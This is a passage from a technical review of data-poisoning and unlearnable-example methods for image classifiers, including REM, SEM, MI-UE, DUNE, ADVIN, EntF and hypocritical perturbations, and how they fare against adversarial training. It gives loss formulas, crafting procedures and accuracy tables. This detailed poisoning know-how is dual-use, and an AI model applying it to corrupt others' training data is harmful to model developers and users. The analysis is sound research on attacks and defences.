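Fang and colleagues added the last term of the second stage after noticing that REM's crafting model still became fairly accurate on clean images. K is the number of classes, and fₖ(xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the crafting model assigns to class k for the clean image xᵢ. The term is zero when the model gives every class the same probability, so it pushes the model towards random guessing on clean images, which is how the poisoner wants the victim's model to behave. It is closer to a mild penalty, though they call it a constraint. With ten classes it cannot exceed 0.09, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss of a random guess is 2.30.

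The next table compares the clean accuracy (in per cent) of models trained on CIFAR-10 with each of the three noises, all made with a poison budget of 8/255 and a simulated training budget of 4/255.

| Training budget | Clean data | REM | SEM | Min-max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.66 | 27.09 | 10.52 | 12.71 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 28.21 | 12.16 | 14.71 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 30.69 | 21.68 | 15.38 |
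| 3/255 | 90.90 | 35.80 | 23.43 | 15.51 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 48.16 | 31.92 | 23.12 |

Both later noises outperform REM in every row. They also remove most of REM's disadvantage in standard training, so a data owner no longer has to choose between protecting against standard and adversarial training.

The gains are smaller on other data. With the same budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, adversarial training on CIFAR-100 reached 64.50% accuracy with clean data, 27.10% with REM, 20.25% with SEM and 23.00% with min-max-min noise. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the figures were 66.62%, 41.66%, 37.82% and 31.64%, in the same order. Liu and colleagues also tried a small face recognition task with ten people and 1,020 training images. At a training budget of 4/255, accuracy was 50.56% with clean data, 19.72% with ordinary error-minimizing noise and 11.11% with SEM, so robust noise adds less there than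 on CIFAR-10.

Neither the random perturbation nor the search that uses less compute extends the range of training budgets the noise can withstand. Zhu and colleagues retested SEM at a poison budget of 8/255 and measured 29.77% accuracy at a training budget of 4/255, in line with the original result. At 6/255, where REM still did a little damage, the victim recovered to 86.82%, compared with 87.54% on clean data.

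### Survival without a robust crafting model

Zhu and colleagues also designed a poison that lasts further, and they made it with a crafting model that never sees an adversarial example. Their starting point is a proposed explanation of why unlearnable examples work at all. Let Z be the features that a trained network computes from a clean image, and Z′ the features it computes from the poisoned copy. The mutual information

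I(Z; Z′) = E[ log( p(z, z′) / (p(z) p(z′)) ) ]

measures how much one tells about the other, and is zero if they are independent. If it is low, what the network has learned about poisoned images should be of little use on clean ones.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions, estimated the information for each pair from a histogram, and averaged the results. For ResNet-18 models after standard training on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712 with clean data, 0.675 with random noise, 0.640 with ordinary error-minimizing noise and 0.575 with SEM. Across the poisons they compared, the loss of information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend.

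To turn this into a method, they derived a bound. If the poisoned features of each class y are roughly Gaussian with covariance Σ_y, then apart from a constant and a small error term

I(Z; Z′) ≤ ½ E over y of log det Σ_y − H(Z′ | Z)

where H(Z′ | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about the poisoned features once the clean ones are known. (The printed theorem has a plus sign before this term, but the proof leads to a minus.) Zhu and colleagues conclude that a poison should make the features within each class as alike as possible, which reduces the covariance.

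The conclusion follows only if H(Z′ | Z) stays the same. The paper treats it as a constant once the noise generator and the training algorithm are fixed, but the generator is what the paper is designing. Halving every poisoned feature, for example, would reduce the covariance but leave the mutual information unchanged, because H(Z′) and H(Z′ | Z) would fall by the same amount. A second theorem shows that an upper bound on the clean error rises as the mutual information falls, but a higher upper bound does not guarantee more errors. The theory is therefore best read as motivation for the method, and the experiments have to show that it works.

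The resulting noise, mutual information unlearnable examples (MI-UE), lowers the following loss for each image j in a batch, where z is the feature vector of a poisoned image and τ is set to 0.1:

log( 1 + Σ over k with yₖ ≠ yⱼ of exp(zⱼ·zₖ/τ) / Σ over k with yₖ = yⱼ of exp(zⱼ·zₖ/τ) )

The loss is low when the features of images in the same class point in the same direction and those of different classes point in different directions. A second term, with a small weight, penalizes the distance between features. The poisoner alternates between updating the noise with this loss and training the crafting model on the poisoned images with ordinary cross-entropy. Most of the effect comes from the direction term. Without it, accuracy after standard training rose from 9.95% to 51.65%. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 3.6 hours.

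Zhu and colleagues tested MI-UE at a poison budget of 8/255 and, for comparison, trained victims on clean CIFAR-10 at each training budget. The entries are clean accuracies in per cent, and the last column gives the difference in percentage points between training on clean data and training on MI-UE data.

| Training budget | Clean data | SEM | MI-UE | Drop from MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.45 | 14.78 | 9.95 | 84.50 |
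| 2/255 | 91.95 | 19.41 | 17.39 | 74.56 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 29.77 | 31.79 | 57.98 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 86.82 | 45.55 | 41.99 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 85.99 | 70.56 | 14.54 |

At 4/255, MI-UE is about as strong as SEM, but at 6/255 SEM no longer works, while MI-UE still removes 42 points. Even when the victim matches the training budget to the poison budget, as *Better Safe Than Sorry* advises, a drop of 14.5 points remains. This is consistent with the containment argument, which guarantees neither a low adversarial loss nor good generalization.

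These results also narrow the conclusion to draw from SEM. A robust crafting model seems necessary when the poisoner makes noise by minimizing the classification loss, but a poisoner who works on the features directly can do without one. It is less clear why working on the features should help against adversarial training, and the mutual information estimates do not explain it. After adversarial training at 8/255, the estimate was 0.704 for clean data, 0.631 for ordinary error-minimizing noise and 0.613 for MI-UE. The estimates for the two poisons are close, yet ordinary error-minimizing noise lowered the victim's accuracy by half a point and MI-UE lowered it by 14.5 points.

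### Colour shifts outside the usual budget

The poisons described so far limit how much each colour value can change, and the victim's adversarial training uses the same kind of limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, add a second perturbation that falls outside this limit. Their method, DUNE, also crafts its poison using models that were not adversarially trained, in this case five checkpoints of one ResNet-18.

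The first branch is ordinary pixel noise with a budget of 8/255. It lowers the loss on a wrong class, three places further along the list of classes, so it is closer to the class-targeted poison by Fowl and colleagues than to error-minimizing noise. The second branch adds a separate constant to each of an image's red, green and blue channels, using the same three constants for every image of a class. A particle swarm search, which moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far, chooses the constants to steer images towards the same wrong class.

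The search penalises a colour shift when any of three measures of image similarity crosses a threshold, but it sets no fixed limit on the shift. The threshold for one measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25/255 per colour value. The other two measures may restrict the shift further, but the total change can exceed 8/255. A victim who trains at 4/255 or 8/255 could not undo a shift of 25/255.

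On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 24.96% accuracy after adversarial training on DUNE images, compared with 32.43% for SEM and 59.12% for REM in the same experiment. Wang and colleagues do not report the training budget or the accuracy of adversarial training on clean data. Since Zhu and colleagues found that SEM stops working at a training budget of 6/255, the budget here was probably smaller. Clean data would then give about 88% to 92%, and DUNE would have lowered accuracy by more than 60 points.

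Most of DUNE's effect comes from the colour shift. In a separate ablation under the same defence, with a single crafting model guiding the search, the victim's accuracy was 78.91% with pixel noise alone, 42.47% with the colour shift alone and 40.70% with both. With all five crafting models, it was 28.96% with the colour shift alone and 24.41% with both. DUNE is therefore strong evidence that adversarial training within a small ℓ∞ ball doesn't protect against changes outside that ball. It is much weaker evidence about which pixel noise of 8/255 can survive, and a direct ranking against REM, SEM or MI-UE would unfairly favour DUNE.

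### Separating the poison from the cost of the defence

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even without poisoning, so a poison's effect is the difference in clean accuracy between two models adversarially trained at the same budget, one on poisoned data and the other on clean data. If the clean model had standard training instead, the difference would also include the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

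This seems to have happened in Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution:

E over x of [ 1 − max over c of p(c | x) ]

The Bayes error is zero if every image determines its class, and rises as the classes overlap. The method estimates p(c | x), the probability that image x belongs to class c, from the labels of the other training images, giving more weight to those with ResNet-18 features close to those of x. It then changes the images by gradient ascent to increase the estimated Bayes error, within a poison budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.057 to 0.245.

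This is nearly the reverse of error-minimizing noise, which makes the classes easier to tell apart in the training data. It has some appeal against adversarial training because overlapping classes make it harder to reach a low adversarial loss on the poisoned images. However, the word "provably" in the title is too strong, because the theorem guarantees only that the estimated Bayes error of the poisoned images does not fall if the steps are small enough. It gives no bound on accuracy on the clean images that the victim's model has to classify. Ordinary error-minimizing noise does great damage in standard training even though its poisoned images are very easy to classify.

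After standard training on the poisoned images, a ResNet-18 scored 28.12%, compared with about 95% on clean data. After adversarial training it scored 74.5%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 21.5% lower than training on the original examples. That implies a clean baseline of 96%, which fits standard training but not adversarial training at any of the usual budgets. They do not state the training budget, but measured against the clean accuracies from Zhu and colleagues, the drop would be about 15 points at a budget of 4/255 and about 11 at 8/255. Since training recipes differ, only a clean run with the same recipe could give the exact effect. The poison probably lowers accuracy under adversarial training, but by much less than reported.

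Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, correctly report the comparison, which shows that their poison mostly fails. They craft the noise using only a linear classifier, which should recognize the class from an image's noise alone and get no useful information from the image once the noise is applied. The whole process takes 41 seconds for CIFAR-10 on their equipment, compared with about 15 hours for REM. In standard training, however, the noise cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% at a poison budget of 8/255.

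The next table shows what remained of this effect after adversarial training, with the poison budget still at 8/255.

| Training budget | Clean data (%) | Poisoned data (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31 | 78.15 | 10.16 |
| 4/255 | 86.41 | 83.36 | 3.05 |
| 8/255 | 80.59 | 79.25 | 1.34 |
| 16/255 | 60.15 | 58.23 | 1.92 |

In the last row, the poisoned model scores 34 points below a model given standard training on clean data, but the poison accounts for only two of those points, so standard training is a misleading baseline here. The table also makes the Bayes-error method's result less certain. If Zhang and colleagues used a recipe that gives 80.59% on clean data, their poison would lower the victim's accuracy by only six points.

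Liu, Chen and Zhang consider the remaining loss a practical victory, because the victim has to pay for adversarial training while the poison costs almost nothing to make. Their point about expense is fair, but it is little help to a data owner who expects the scraper to pay for that training.

They also argue that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. In their experiments, training on half-poisoned data made networks more vulnerable to a one-step attack that exploits linear behaviour, for all eight poisons tested, including REM. But vulnerability is only an indirect sign of linearity, and a result from Zhu and colleagues counts against the explanation. They trained linear classifiers on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and got 32% to 37% accuracy, only a few points below the 39% for clean data. Deep networks trained on the same images scored between 10%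 and 24%. If the poison merely reduced a deep network to a linear one, the network should do about as well as the linear classifier.

Another experiment by Liu, Chen and Zhang shows how their noise differs from REM noise. They added perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen clean test images and checked whether a network trained on the poisoned data would predict the perturbation's class. With their own noise it did so for 96.36% of the images, so the network associates that noise with a class whatever image it is added to. With REM the figure was 17.97%, which suggests that REM noise depends on the image it was made for.

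## Poisons that add robust features of other classes

Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisoning moves images towards wrong classes. It fails against adversarial training because the model used to craft the poison had standard training, and most of the features it supplies are too brittle to survive. Two later attacks also move images towards other classes, but they target features that adversarial training keeps.

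### Inducing noise

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, developed adversarially inducing noise (ADVIN) by changing the method of Fowl and colleagues in three ways. They used an adversarially trained crafting model, gave every class a fixed wrong class as its target, and alternated between updating the poison and training the crafting model. They tested each change by adversarially training a ResNet-18 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a budget of 32/255.

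To test whether the crafting model mattered, they used 200 steps of PGD to craft noise against two networks trained on clean images, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. Noise from the standard network barely affected the victim, while noise from the robust network lowered the victim's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. A perturbation that changes a robust network's prediction has to alter patterns that such a network relies on, and the victim's search for adversarial perturbations within 8/255 during training cannot erase all of those patterns.

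The choice of wrong class also mattered. Wang and colleagues compared five rules for choosing it, all with a robust crafting model. One rule drew a class at random for each image. Another took the class to which the crafting model gave the lowest probability, and a third took the wrong class to which it gave the highest. Adversarial training remained effective against all three. The two rules that worked gave every image in a class the same target and gave each class a different target. One used the next class in the list, so aeroplanes got cars as their target, cars got birds, and trucks, which come last, got aeroplanes. The other swapped neighbouring classes in pairs. Both cut robust accuracy to between 30% and 35%.

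Random targets fail because the added features do not correlate with the label. Car features are added to a tenth of the aeroplanes, a tenth of the birds and so on, so the network has to use the rest of the image to predict the label. Least-likely targets also vary from image to image, and they can coincide across classes. If many cats and many dogs receive frog features, those features do not help to tell cats from dogs. Under a consistent map, by contrast, car features are added to every aeroplane and to no other class, so the added features predict "aeroplane" perfectly in the training data. Real cars in the test set also have these features, which the network has learned to label "aeroplane".

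### Alternating between the poison and the crafting model

A crafting model that has finished training on clean images differs a good deal from the victim's network, which starts from random parameters and sees only poisoned ones. To narrow this gap, Wang and colleagues also started the crafting model from random parameters. If m(y) is the wrong class assigned to class y, the poisoner alternates between two problems:

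pᵢ = the p with ‖p‖ ≤ ρᵤ that minimizes L(f(xᵢ + p; θ), m(yᵢ))

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖aᵢ‖ ≤ ρₐ of L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ + aᵢ; θ), m(yᵢ)) ]

Each round runs 60 steps of PGD on the poison, with a step size of 2/255, followed by 30 updates of adversarial training on the poisoned images with their wrong labels. The rounds stop when the crafting model assigns the intended wrong class to 99% of the poisoned images. This usually takes at most five rounds, less than one pass through the data. The poisoner then publishes the images with their correct labels. Alternating between crafting and training lowered the victim's robust accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 31.4% when the crafting model was trained in advance.

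Wang and colleagues again attribute the result to the noise putting robust features of class m(y) into images of class y. That is a fair description when the crafting model has learned from correctly labelled images, but in the alternating version it trains only on wrong labels. Every aeroplane in its training data is labelled "car" and every car "bird", so its "car" output learns to respond to aeroplanes. Because the map is one-to-one, it only renames the ten outputs, and a network with random parameters does not favour one naming over another. Setting m(y) = y should therefore give the same kind of noise. The two problems above would then define error-minimizing noise made with an adversarially trained crafting model. Bin Fang and colleagues later proposed this method, with an extra penalty, as min-max-min.

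The victim's mistakes support this reading. Both consistent maps assign truck features to images of ships, so the victim should mistake trucks for ships. When the test images were adversarially perturbed, it tended to do so under the pairwise map, but under the cyclic map it tended to mistake trucks for aeroplanes. The share of perturbed ships classified as aeroplanes rose from 12% with clean training data to 53% and 54% under the two maps, although neither map assigns ship features to aeroplanes. Wang and colleagues also tried the alternating procedure with standard instead of adversarial training of the crafting model. The victim's clean accuracy was then about 69% and its robust accuracy about 6%, close to their results for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

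If the map only renames the outputs, the choice among one-to-one maps should not matter. Wang and colleagues tried four in the full method and got clean accuracies from 54.92% to 63.69% and robust accuracies from 0.57% to 7.92%. Swapping similar classes was the least effective. They report one result for each map, so it is hard to tell whether this is a real effect or a difference between random starts.

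### What inducing noise achieves

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, after adversarial training at a radius of 8/255. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at the same radius. All three poisons have a budget of 32/255. SVHN is a data set of photographed house numbers.

| Data set | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poisoning | ADVIN |
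|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.14 / 51.71 | 73.42 / 13.34 | 78.83 / 47.89 | 56.52 / 0.57 |
| SVHN | 91.43 / 56.88 | 58.54 / 2.84 | 87.52 / 43.49 | 63.88 / 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.52 / 27.18 | 51.45 / 21.84 | 51.21 / 24.81 | 46.72 / 11.52 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the model loses almost all of its robustness. A victim who checked only performance on the training set would not notice a problem, because robust accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 training images is above 95%, compared with about 70% on clean ones.

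The poison budget of 32/255 is an eighth of the colour range and four times the victim's training budget. Images remain recognizable under noise of this size, but it is well above the 8/255 that most of the literature treats as imperceptible. The large budget also accounts for much of the damage. At this budget, ordinary error-minimizing noise cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.71% to 13.34%, and on SVHN it lowered clean accuracy further than ADVIN did. In another team's experiments, REM used half the poison budget and still lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 further than ADVIN did.

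Wang and colleagues also varied the victim's training budget while keeping the poison the same. The entries are again clean and robust accuracies in per cent.

| Training budget | Clean data | ADVIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62 / 29.26 | 18.05 / 0 |
| 4/255 | 90.17 / 41.05 | 22.16 / 0 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 / 51.71 | 56.52 / 0.57 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 / 52.54 | 67.36 / 44.25 |
| 32/255 | 34.50 / 29.38 | 32.53 / 27.83 |

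When the adversarial training budget is half the poison budget, clean accuracy is within a point of the clean baseline, and the loss of robust accuracy falls from 51 points to eight. When the budgets are equal, the poison lowers clean and robust accuracy by about two points each. ADVIN therefore does not refute the equal-budget claim in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. It is effective in practice because matching such a large poison budget greatly reduces accuracy. Adversarial training at 32/255 gives only 34.50% clean accuracy even when the training data is unpoisoned.

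When the crafting model was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation, the victim's clean accuracy fell to 44.87% and its robust accuracy to 1.49%. Separately, confining the noise to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, gave clean and robust accuracies of 44.16% and 0.76%, so the patch reduced clean accuracy more than noise over the whole image did. A patch of 8 × 8 pixels was much weaker, at 72.19% and 19.69%. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the 16 × 16 patch was so effective.

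They also tried the method on a data set of faces, with 5,338 training photographs of ten people. Clean accuracy was 81.34% after adversarial training on the original photographs and 40.82% after adversarial training on the poisoned ones, which is still about four times the rate of random guessing.

### Entangled features

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged the equal-budget claim with an attack called entangled features (EntF), which limits the poison to 8/255 and lets the victim train at the same budget. EntF is meant to make the classes overlap so that the poisoned images are less useful for learning any rule, whereas a consistent map gives the network a false rule to learn.

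The poisoner first trains a reference model on clean images. The code released by Wen and colleagues has a setting for how robust this model is, and its example command uses a radius of 4/255, half the poison budget. This is probably a compromise. Noise made with a non-robust model would target brittle features that the victim ignores, while a very robust model's features would be hard to change with only 8/255.

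The reference model turns each image x into a feature vector g(x), the list of numbers from which its final layer computes the class. For each class c, the poisoner averages these vectors over the n_c training images of the class to get a centroid:

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ over i with yᵢ = c of g(xᵢ)

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, describe the two versions of the attack. The "push" version moves each image away from the centroid of its own class, and the "pull" version moves it towards the centroid of the nearest other class:

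push: max over ‖p‖ ≤ ρᵤ of ‖g(x + p) − μ_y‖

pull: min over ‖p‖ ≤ ρᵤ of ‖g(x + p) − μ_c‖, where c is the nearest class other than y

Pushing scatters the images of a class into the regions of other classes. Pulling moves neighbouring classes, such as cats and dogs, towards each other. Neither version needs to assign each class its own target, because the aim is to blur the labels rather than replace one with another.

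The pull version resembles one of the rules that failed for Wang and colleagues, which targeted the most likely wrong class for each image. Their test measured robust accuracy with a poison budget of 32/255, while the EntF results are for clean accuracy at 8/255, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. Their test still suggests that the distance in feature space, the size of the noise or the robustness of the reference model matters.

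### The result at equal budgets

With both budgets at 8/255, Wen and colleagues measured a drop of 13.31 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They put this at seven times the effect of earlier methods, which would make the earlier drop about two points. They also found that the 50,000 poisoned images were no more useful for training the victim than a clean set with 83% of the images removed, which leaves about 8,500.

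An experiment by Wang and colleagues makes the comparison plausible. They adversarially trained a model on a random fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 images and got 73.98% clean accuracy, 11 points less than with the whole set. The result also shows that accuracy falls slowly as data is removed, so a poison can destroy most of a data set's value and still leave a usable classifier. A scraper with few images of its own would still gain from the poisoned ones.

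Zhu and colleagues later retested EntF at a poison budget of 8/255 with several training budgets. The first three numeric columns show clean accuracy in per cent, and the last shows the drop in percentage points.

| Training budget | Clean data | EntF | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.45 | 91.96 | 2.49 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 81.38 | 10.57 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 77.95 | 11.82 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 76.84 | 10.70 |
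| 8/255 | 85.10 | 75.72 | 9.38 |

The drop at equal budgets is about four points smaller than the original one, but still far larger than for most other poisons. None of the eight other earlier poisons in the same comparison removed more than 2.4 points at a training budget of 8/255. Only MI-UE, Zhu and colleagues' own poison, removed more.

In Zhu and colleagues' own results, EntF lowers the victim's accuracy, compared with clean data, slightly more at a training budget of 2/255 than at 8/255. They nevertheless describe it as ineffective against small training budgets. It only looks weak there because poisons such as REM and MI-UE do so much more damage. EntF nearly fails only under standard training.

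### How the drop fits the containment argument

EntF is consistent with the containment argument. The adversarial loss on the poisoned images is still an upper bound on the loss on the clean ones, but overlapping classes can keep that bound high.

A feature measured in steps of 1/255 might have the value +12 for cats and −12 for dogs. Adversarial training at a radius of 8 can shift these values to +4 and −4 at worst, so the feature still separates the classes and counts as robust. If a poisoner with the same budget first moves every image 8 steps towards the other class, the published values are +4 for cats and −4 for dogs. When the victim's adversarial training moves them another 8 steps, a cat can reach −4 and a dog +4.

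The sets of values that the search can reach now overlap between −4 and +4. In the worst case, a classifier that uses only this feature can do no better than give each class a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). Its loss on the clean images is the same. The inequality holds exactly and all the clean images lie inside the balls that the victim searched, yet the model has learned nothing from a feature that was robust before the poisoning.

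A victim with standard training would do well on these images, since +4 and −4 are still on the correct sides of zero. A larger training budget hurts the victim because it widens the overlap, and Wen and colleagues report that EntF remains effective when the training budget is larger than the poison budget. With REM, by contrast, the victim recovers by training at a larger radius.

The example may also explain why the drop is moderate and why it changes so little with the training budget. Adversarial training at a radius t can use any feature stronger than t in clean data, but after the poison moves the images 8 steps, it can only use features stronger than t + 8. At every t, the features with strengths between t and t + 8 are lost, and stronger ones survive. In the linear model of *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, where perturbations towards the wrong class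 are harmless, the robust feature is stronger than the two shifts combined. Real images presumably contain features of many strengths, and a poison of 8/255 can't shift all of them by the full 8 steps at once.

EntF therefore refutes the practical claim that equal budgets are enough to restore accuracy, but it doesn't contradict the theorem behind that claim. A poisoner can also avoid the theorem by using perturbations it doesn't cover. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) bounds the poison with a different kind of ball from the one the victim searches. This poison stayed effective as the two budgets approached each other, whereas REM lost its effect and sometimes helped the victim. But a clean image may lie outside the victim's ball even when the two radii are numerically equal, so this result is weaker evidence against the equal-budget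 claim than the accuracy drop from EntF.

Wen and colleagues also tested EntF against ensemble defences and against adaptive ones, which a victim designs with knowledge of the attack. They report that EntF also works against these defences. The adaptive tests matter because a poison that works only on a victim who doesn't know about the attack would be weak evidence about adversarial training as a general defence.

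### Which features each kind of training exposes

EntF has the opposite weakness to Fowl and colleagues' poison. It nearly fails against standard training because it blurs the features of a mildly robust model but leaves many brittle features in place, and an ordinary network can still learn the classes from those. Wen and colleagues concluded that a poisoner who does not know how the victim will train should attack both kinds of features, and they demonstrated a hybrid attack that harms both standard and adversarial training.

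A poison that teaches a network a false rule does not need such a combination. ADVIN's noise came from an adversarially trained model, yet it cut accuracy after standard training from 94.60% to 13.12% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.11% to 2.39% on CIFAR-100. Standard training can also learn robust patterns, so one pattern that is easy enough to learn can mislead both kinds of training. A poison that tries to deprive the network of useful information, as EntF does, has to spoil every feature the network could use instead.

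Wang and colleagues go further and call robust features necessary for defeating adversarial training. Their test with crafting models trained in advance supports this. But their alternating procedure left the victim with only about 6% robust accuracy even when the crafting model had standard training, so a poison with four times the training budget can evidently survive without a robust crafting model. MI-UE doesn't need one even when the budgets are equal.

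## Why hypocritical perturbations defeat adversarial training in a Gaussian model

The poisons described so far aim to lower clean accuracy, although some also reduce robust accuracy. Hypocritical perturbations leave clean accuracy high, and sometimes raise it, while removing the robustness that the victim trained for. They can do this even when the poison budget is no larger than the training budget.

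The containment argument does not rule out such an attack, because it covers the clean images but not all of their neighbours. In a simple model with Gaussian data, one can calculate exactly how a poisoner exploits this gap.

### The stability attack

In 2022, Tao and colleagues introduced the term "stability attack" for poisoning meant to lower the robust accuracy of the victim's model. Let p stand for all the perturbations the poisoner adds to the training set, each of size at most ε, and let f_p be the model that results from training on the poisoned images. A delusive attack seeks

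max over p of E[ L(f_p(x), y) ]

where E is the average over clean test data. A stability attack seeks

max over p of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_p(x + δ), y) ]

The second objective adds an attacker who perturbs the test images. Tao and colleagues use the same ε for the poison budget and the test-time attack radius, and by convention the victim also trains at that radius. Wang and colleagues gave the poisoner four times the victim's training budget when they used inducing noise to remove robustness.

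Standard training produces models with almost no robustness even on clean data, so a stability attack matters only against adversarial training. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organization that releases internal data for peer assessment but does not want competitors to build a robust model from it. Such an organization can perturb every image before release, as the analysis assumes.

The definition of a stability attack concerns the poisoner's aim, not the method. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) adopts it and counts error-minimizing noise and REM as stability attacks, although the designers of both aimed to lower clean accuracy.

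Neither objective has a practical exact solution for a deep network, so Tao and colleagues use a shortcut. They train a crafting model g in advance, keep it fixed, and perturb each training image to lower the loss on its true label:

min over ‖pᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(xᵢ + pᵢ), yᵢ)

This is a hypocritical perturbation. It is the reverse of Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisoning and, unlike error-minimizing noise, it uses a fixed crafting model.

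The name "hypocritical perturbations" comes from earlier work by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020). *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* describes a "false friend" who perturbs the images used to check a finished model so that a bad model passes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels classified 9.8% of the clean images correctly and 100% of the perturbed ones. A stability attack applies the same kind of perturbation to the training data.

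### One strong feature and many weak ones

The Gaussian model is nearly the same as the one in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, with one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ ~ N(y, σ²), and x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, σ²)

Here η is much smaller than 1. The two classes are mirror images, so we need to follow only the means for y = +1, which are 1 for the strong feature and η for each weak feature.

Tao and colleagues compare two linear classifiers, which predict the label from the sign of a weighted sum. The natural classifier weights each feature by its mean:

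f_nat(x) = sign(x₁ + ηx₂ + … + ηx_{d+1})

No classifier has higher clean accuracy on this data. The robust classifier uses only the strong feature:

f_rob(x) = sign(x₁)

For a linear classifier with weights w, both kinds of accuracy have a closed formula. Let μ be the vector of means. The weighted sum for a positive example is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An attacker with radius r does the most damage by moving every feature by r against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Therefore

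clean accuracy = Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂) )

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − r‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) states the same formulas as error rates. The term r‖w‖₁ is what makes the natural classifier brittle. Each weak feature has a small weight, but a few hundred of them together give the attacker far more to work with than the strong feature does.

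*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original version of this model to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. In that version, the strong feature is wrong for some examples. If it is wrong 5% of the time, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against an attack of radius 2η. Tao and colleagues replaced this feature with a Gaussian one. When the noise is low, the Gaussian feature alone is almost always right, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. If adversarial training fails to find such a classifier, the cause is the poison rather than a conflict built into the data.

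### How adversarial training shrinks the means

Suppose the training data, poisoned or not, has means m₁, …, m_{d+1}, and the victim trains at a budget of b. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the highest robust accuracy on this data, which are the weights that maximize

(w·m − b‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂

The top of the fraction is a sum with one term per feature. A feature with a positive weight wᵢ contributes wᵢmᵢ − bwᵢ, or wᵢ(mᵢ − b). If mᵢ is greater than b, the feature therefore counts as though its mean were mᵢ − b. If mᵢ lies between zero and b, a positive weight makes the sum smaller and a negative weight makes it smaller still, so the best weight is zero. Negative means work the same way with the signs reversed. In short, each mean m becomes

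S_b(m) = m − b if m > b, 0 if −b ≤ m ≤ b, and m + b if m < −b

The remaining problem is standard training on data with means S_b(mᵢ), and its solution weights each feature i by S_b(mᵢ). Adversarial training at budget b thus gives the same classifier as standard training would if each mean were moved toward zero by b, and any mean smaller than b in magnitude were set to zero.

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove the rule for linear classifiers, including when one class is more common than the other. They also show that, when the classes are equally common, minimizing any strictly decreasing loss gives the same weights as minimizing the number of errors. This matters because practical training minimizes a smooth loss, whereas the theorems of Tao and colleagues are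 stated in terms of the number of errors.

Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave some weight even to weakly predictive features, while the robust one ignored all features below a certain strength.

An example in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) shows that the rule depends heavily on how the signal is spread across features. In one data set, a single feature has mean 6 and the others have mean zero. In another, all d features have mean 6/√d. With unit noise and no attack, both can be classified with an error rate of about one in a billion. An attack of radius 6/√d can reduce every mean in the second data set to zero, so no classifier does better than guessing. The same attack reduces the one useful mean in the first data set by only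 6/√d, which is negligible when d is large.

### Shifts against the label and towards it

If the natural classifier serves as the crafting model, with the usual logistic loss, the best hypocritical perturbation moves every feature by the full ε towards the label, which raises all the means by ε. The adversarial perturbation moves every feature by ε the other way, which lowers all the means by ε.

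In their first theorem, Tao and colleagues prove that when the poison lowers the feature means to 1 − ε and η − ε, adversarial training with a budget of ε still gives the robust classifier, provided that η/2 ≤ ε < 1/2. Both conditions follow from the shrinkage rule. The weak features disappear if η − ε ≤ ε, which requires ε ≥ η/2. The strong feature remains if 1 − ε > ε, which requires ε < 1/2. Its mean shrinks to 1 − 2ε, but this does not change any prediction because it is the only feature left.

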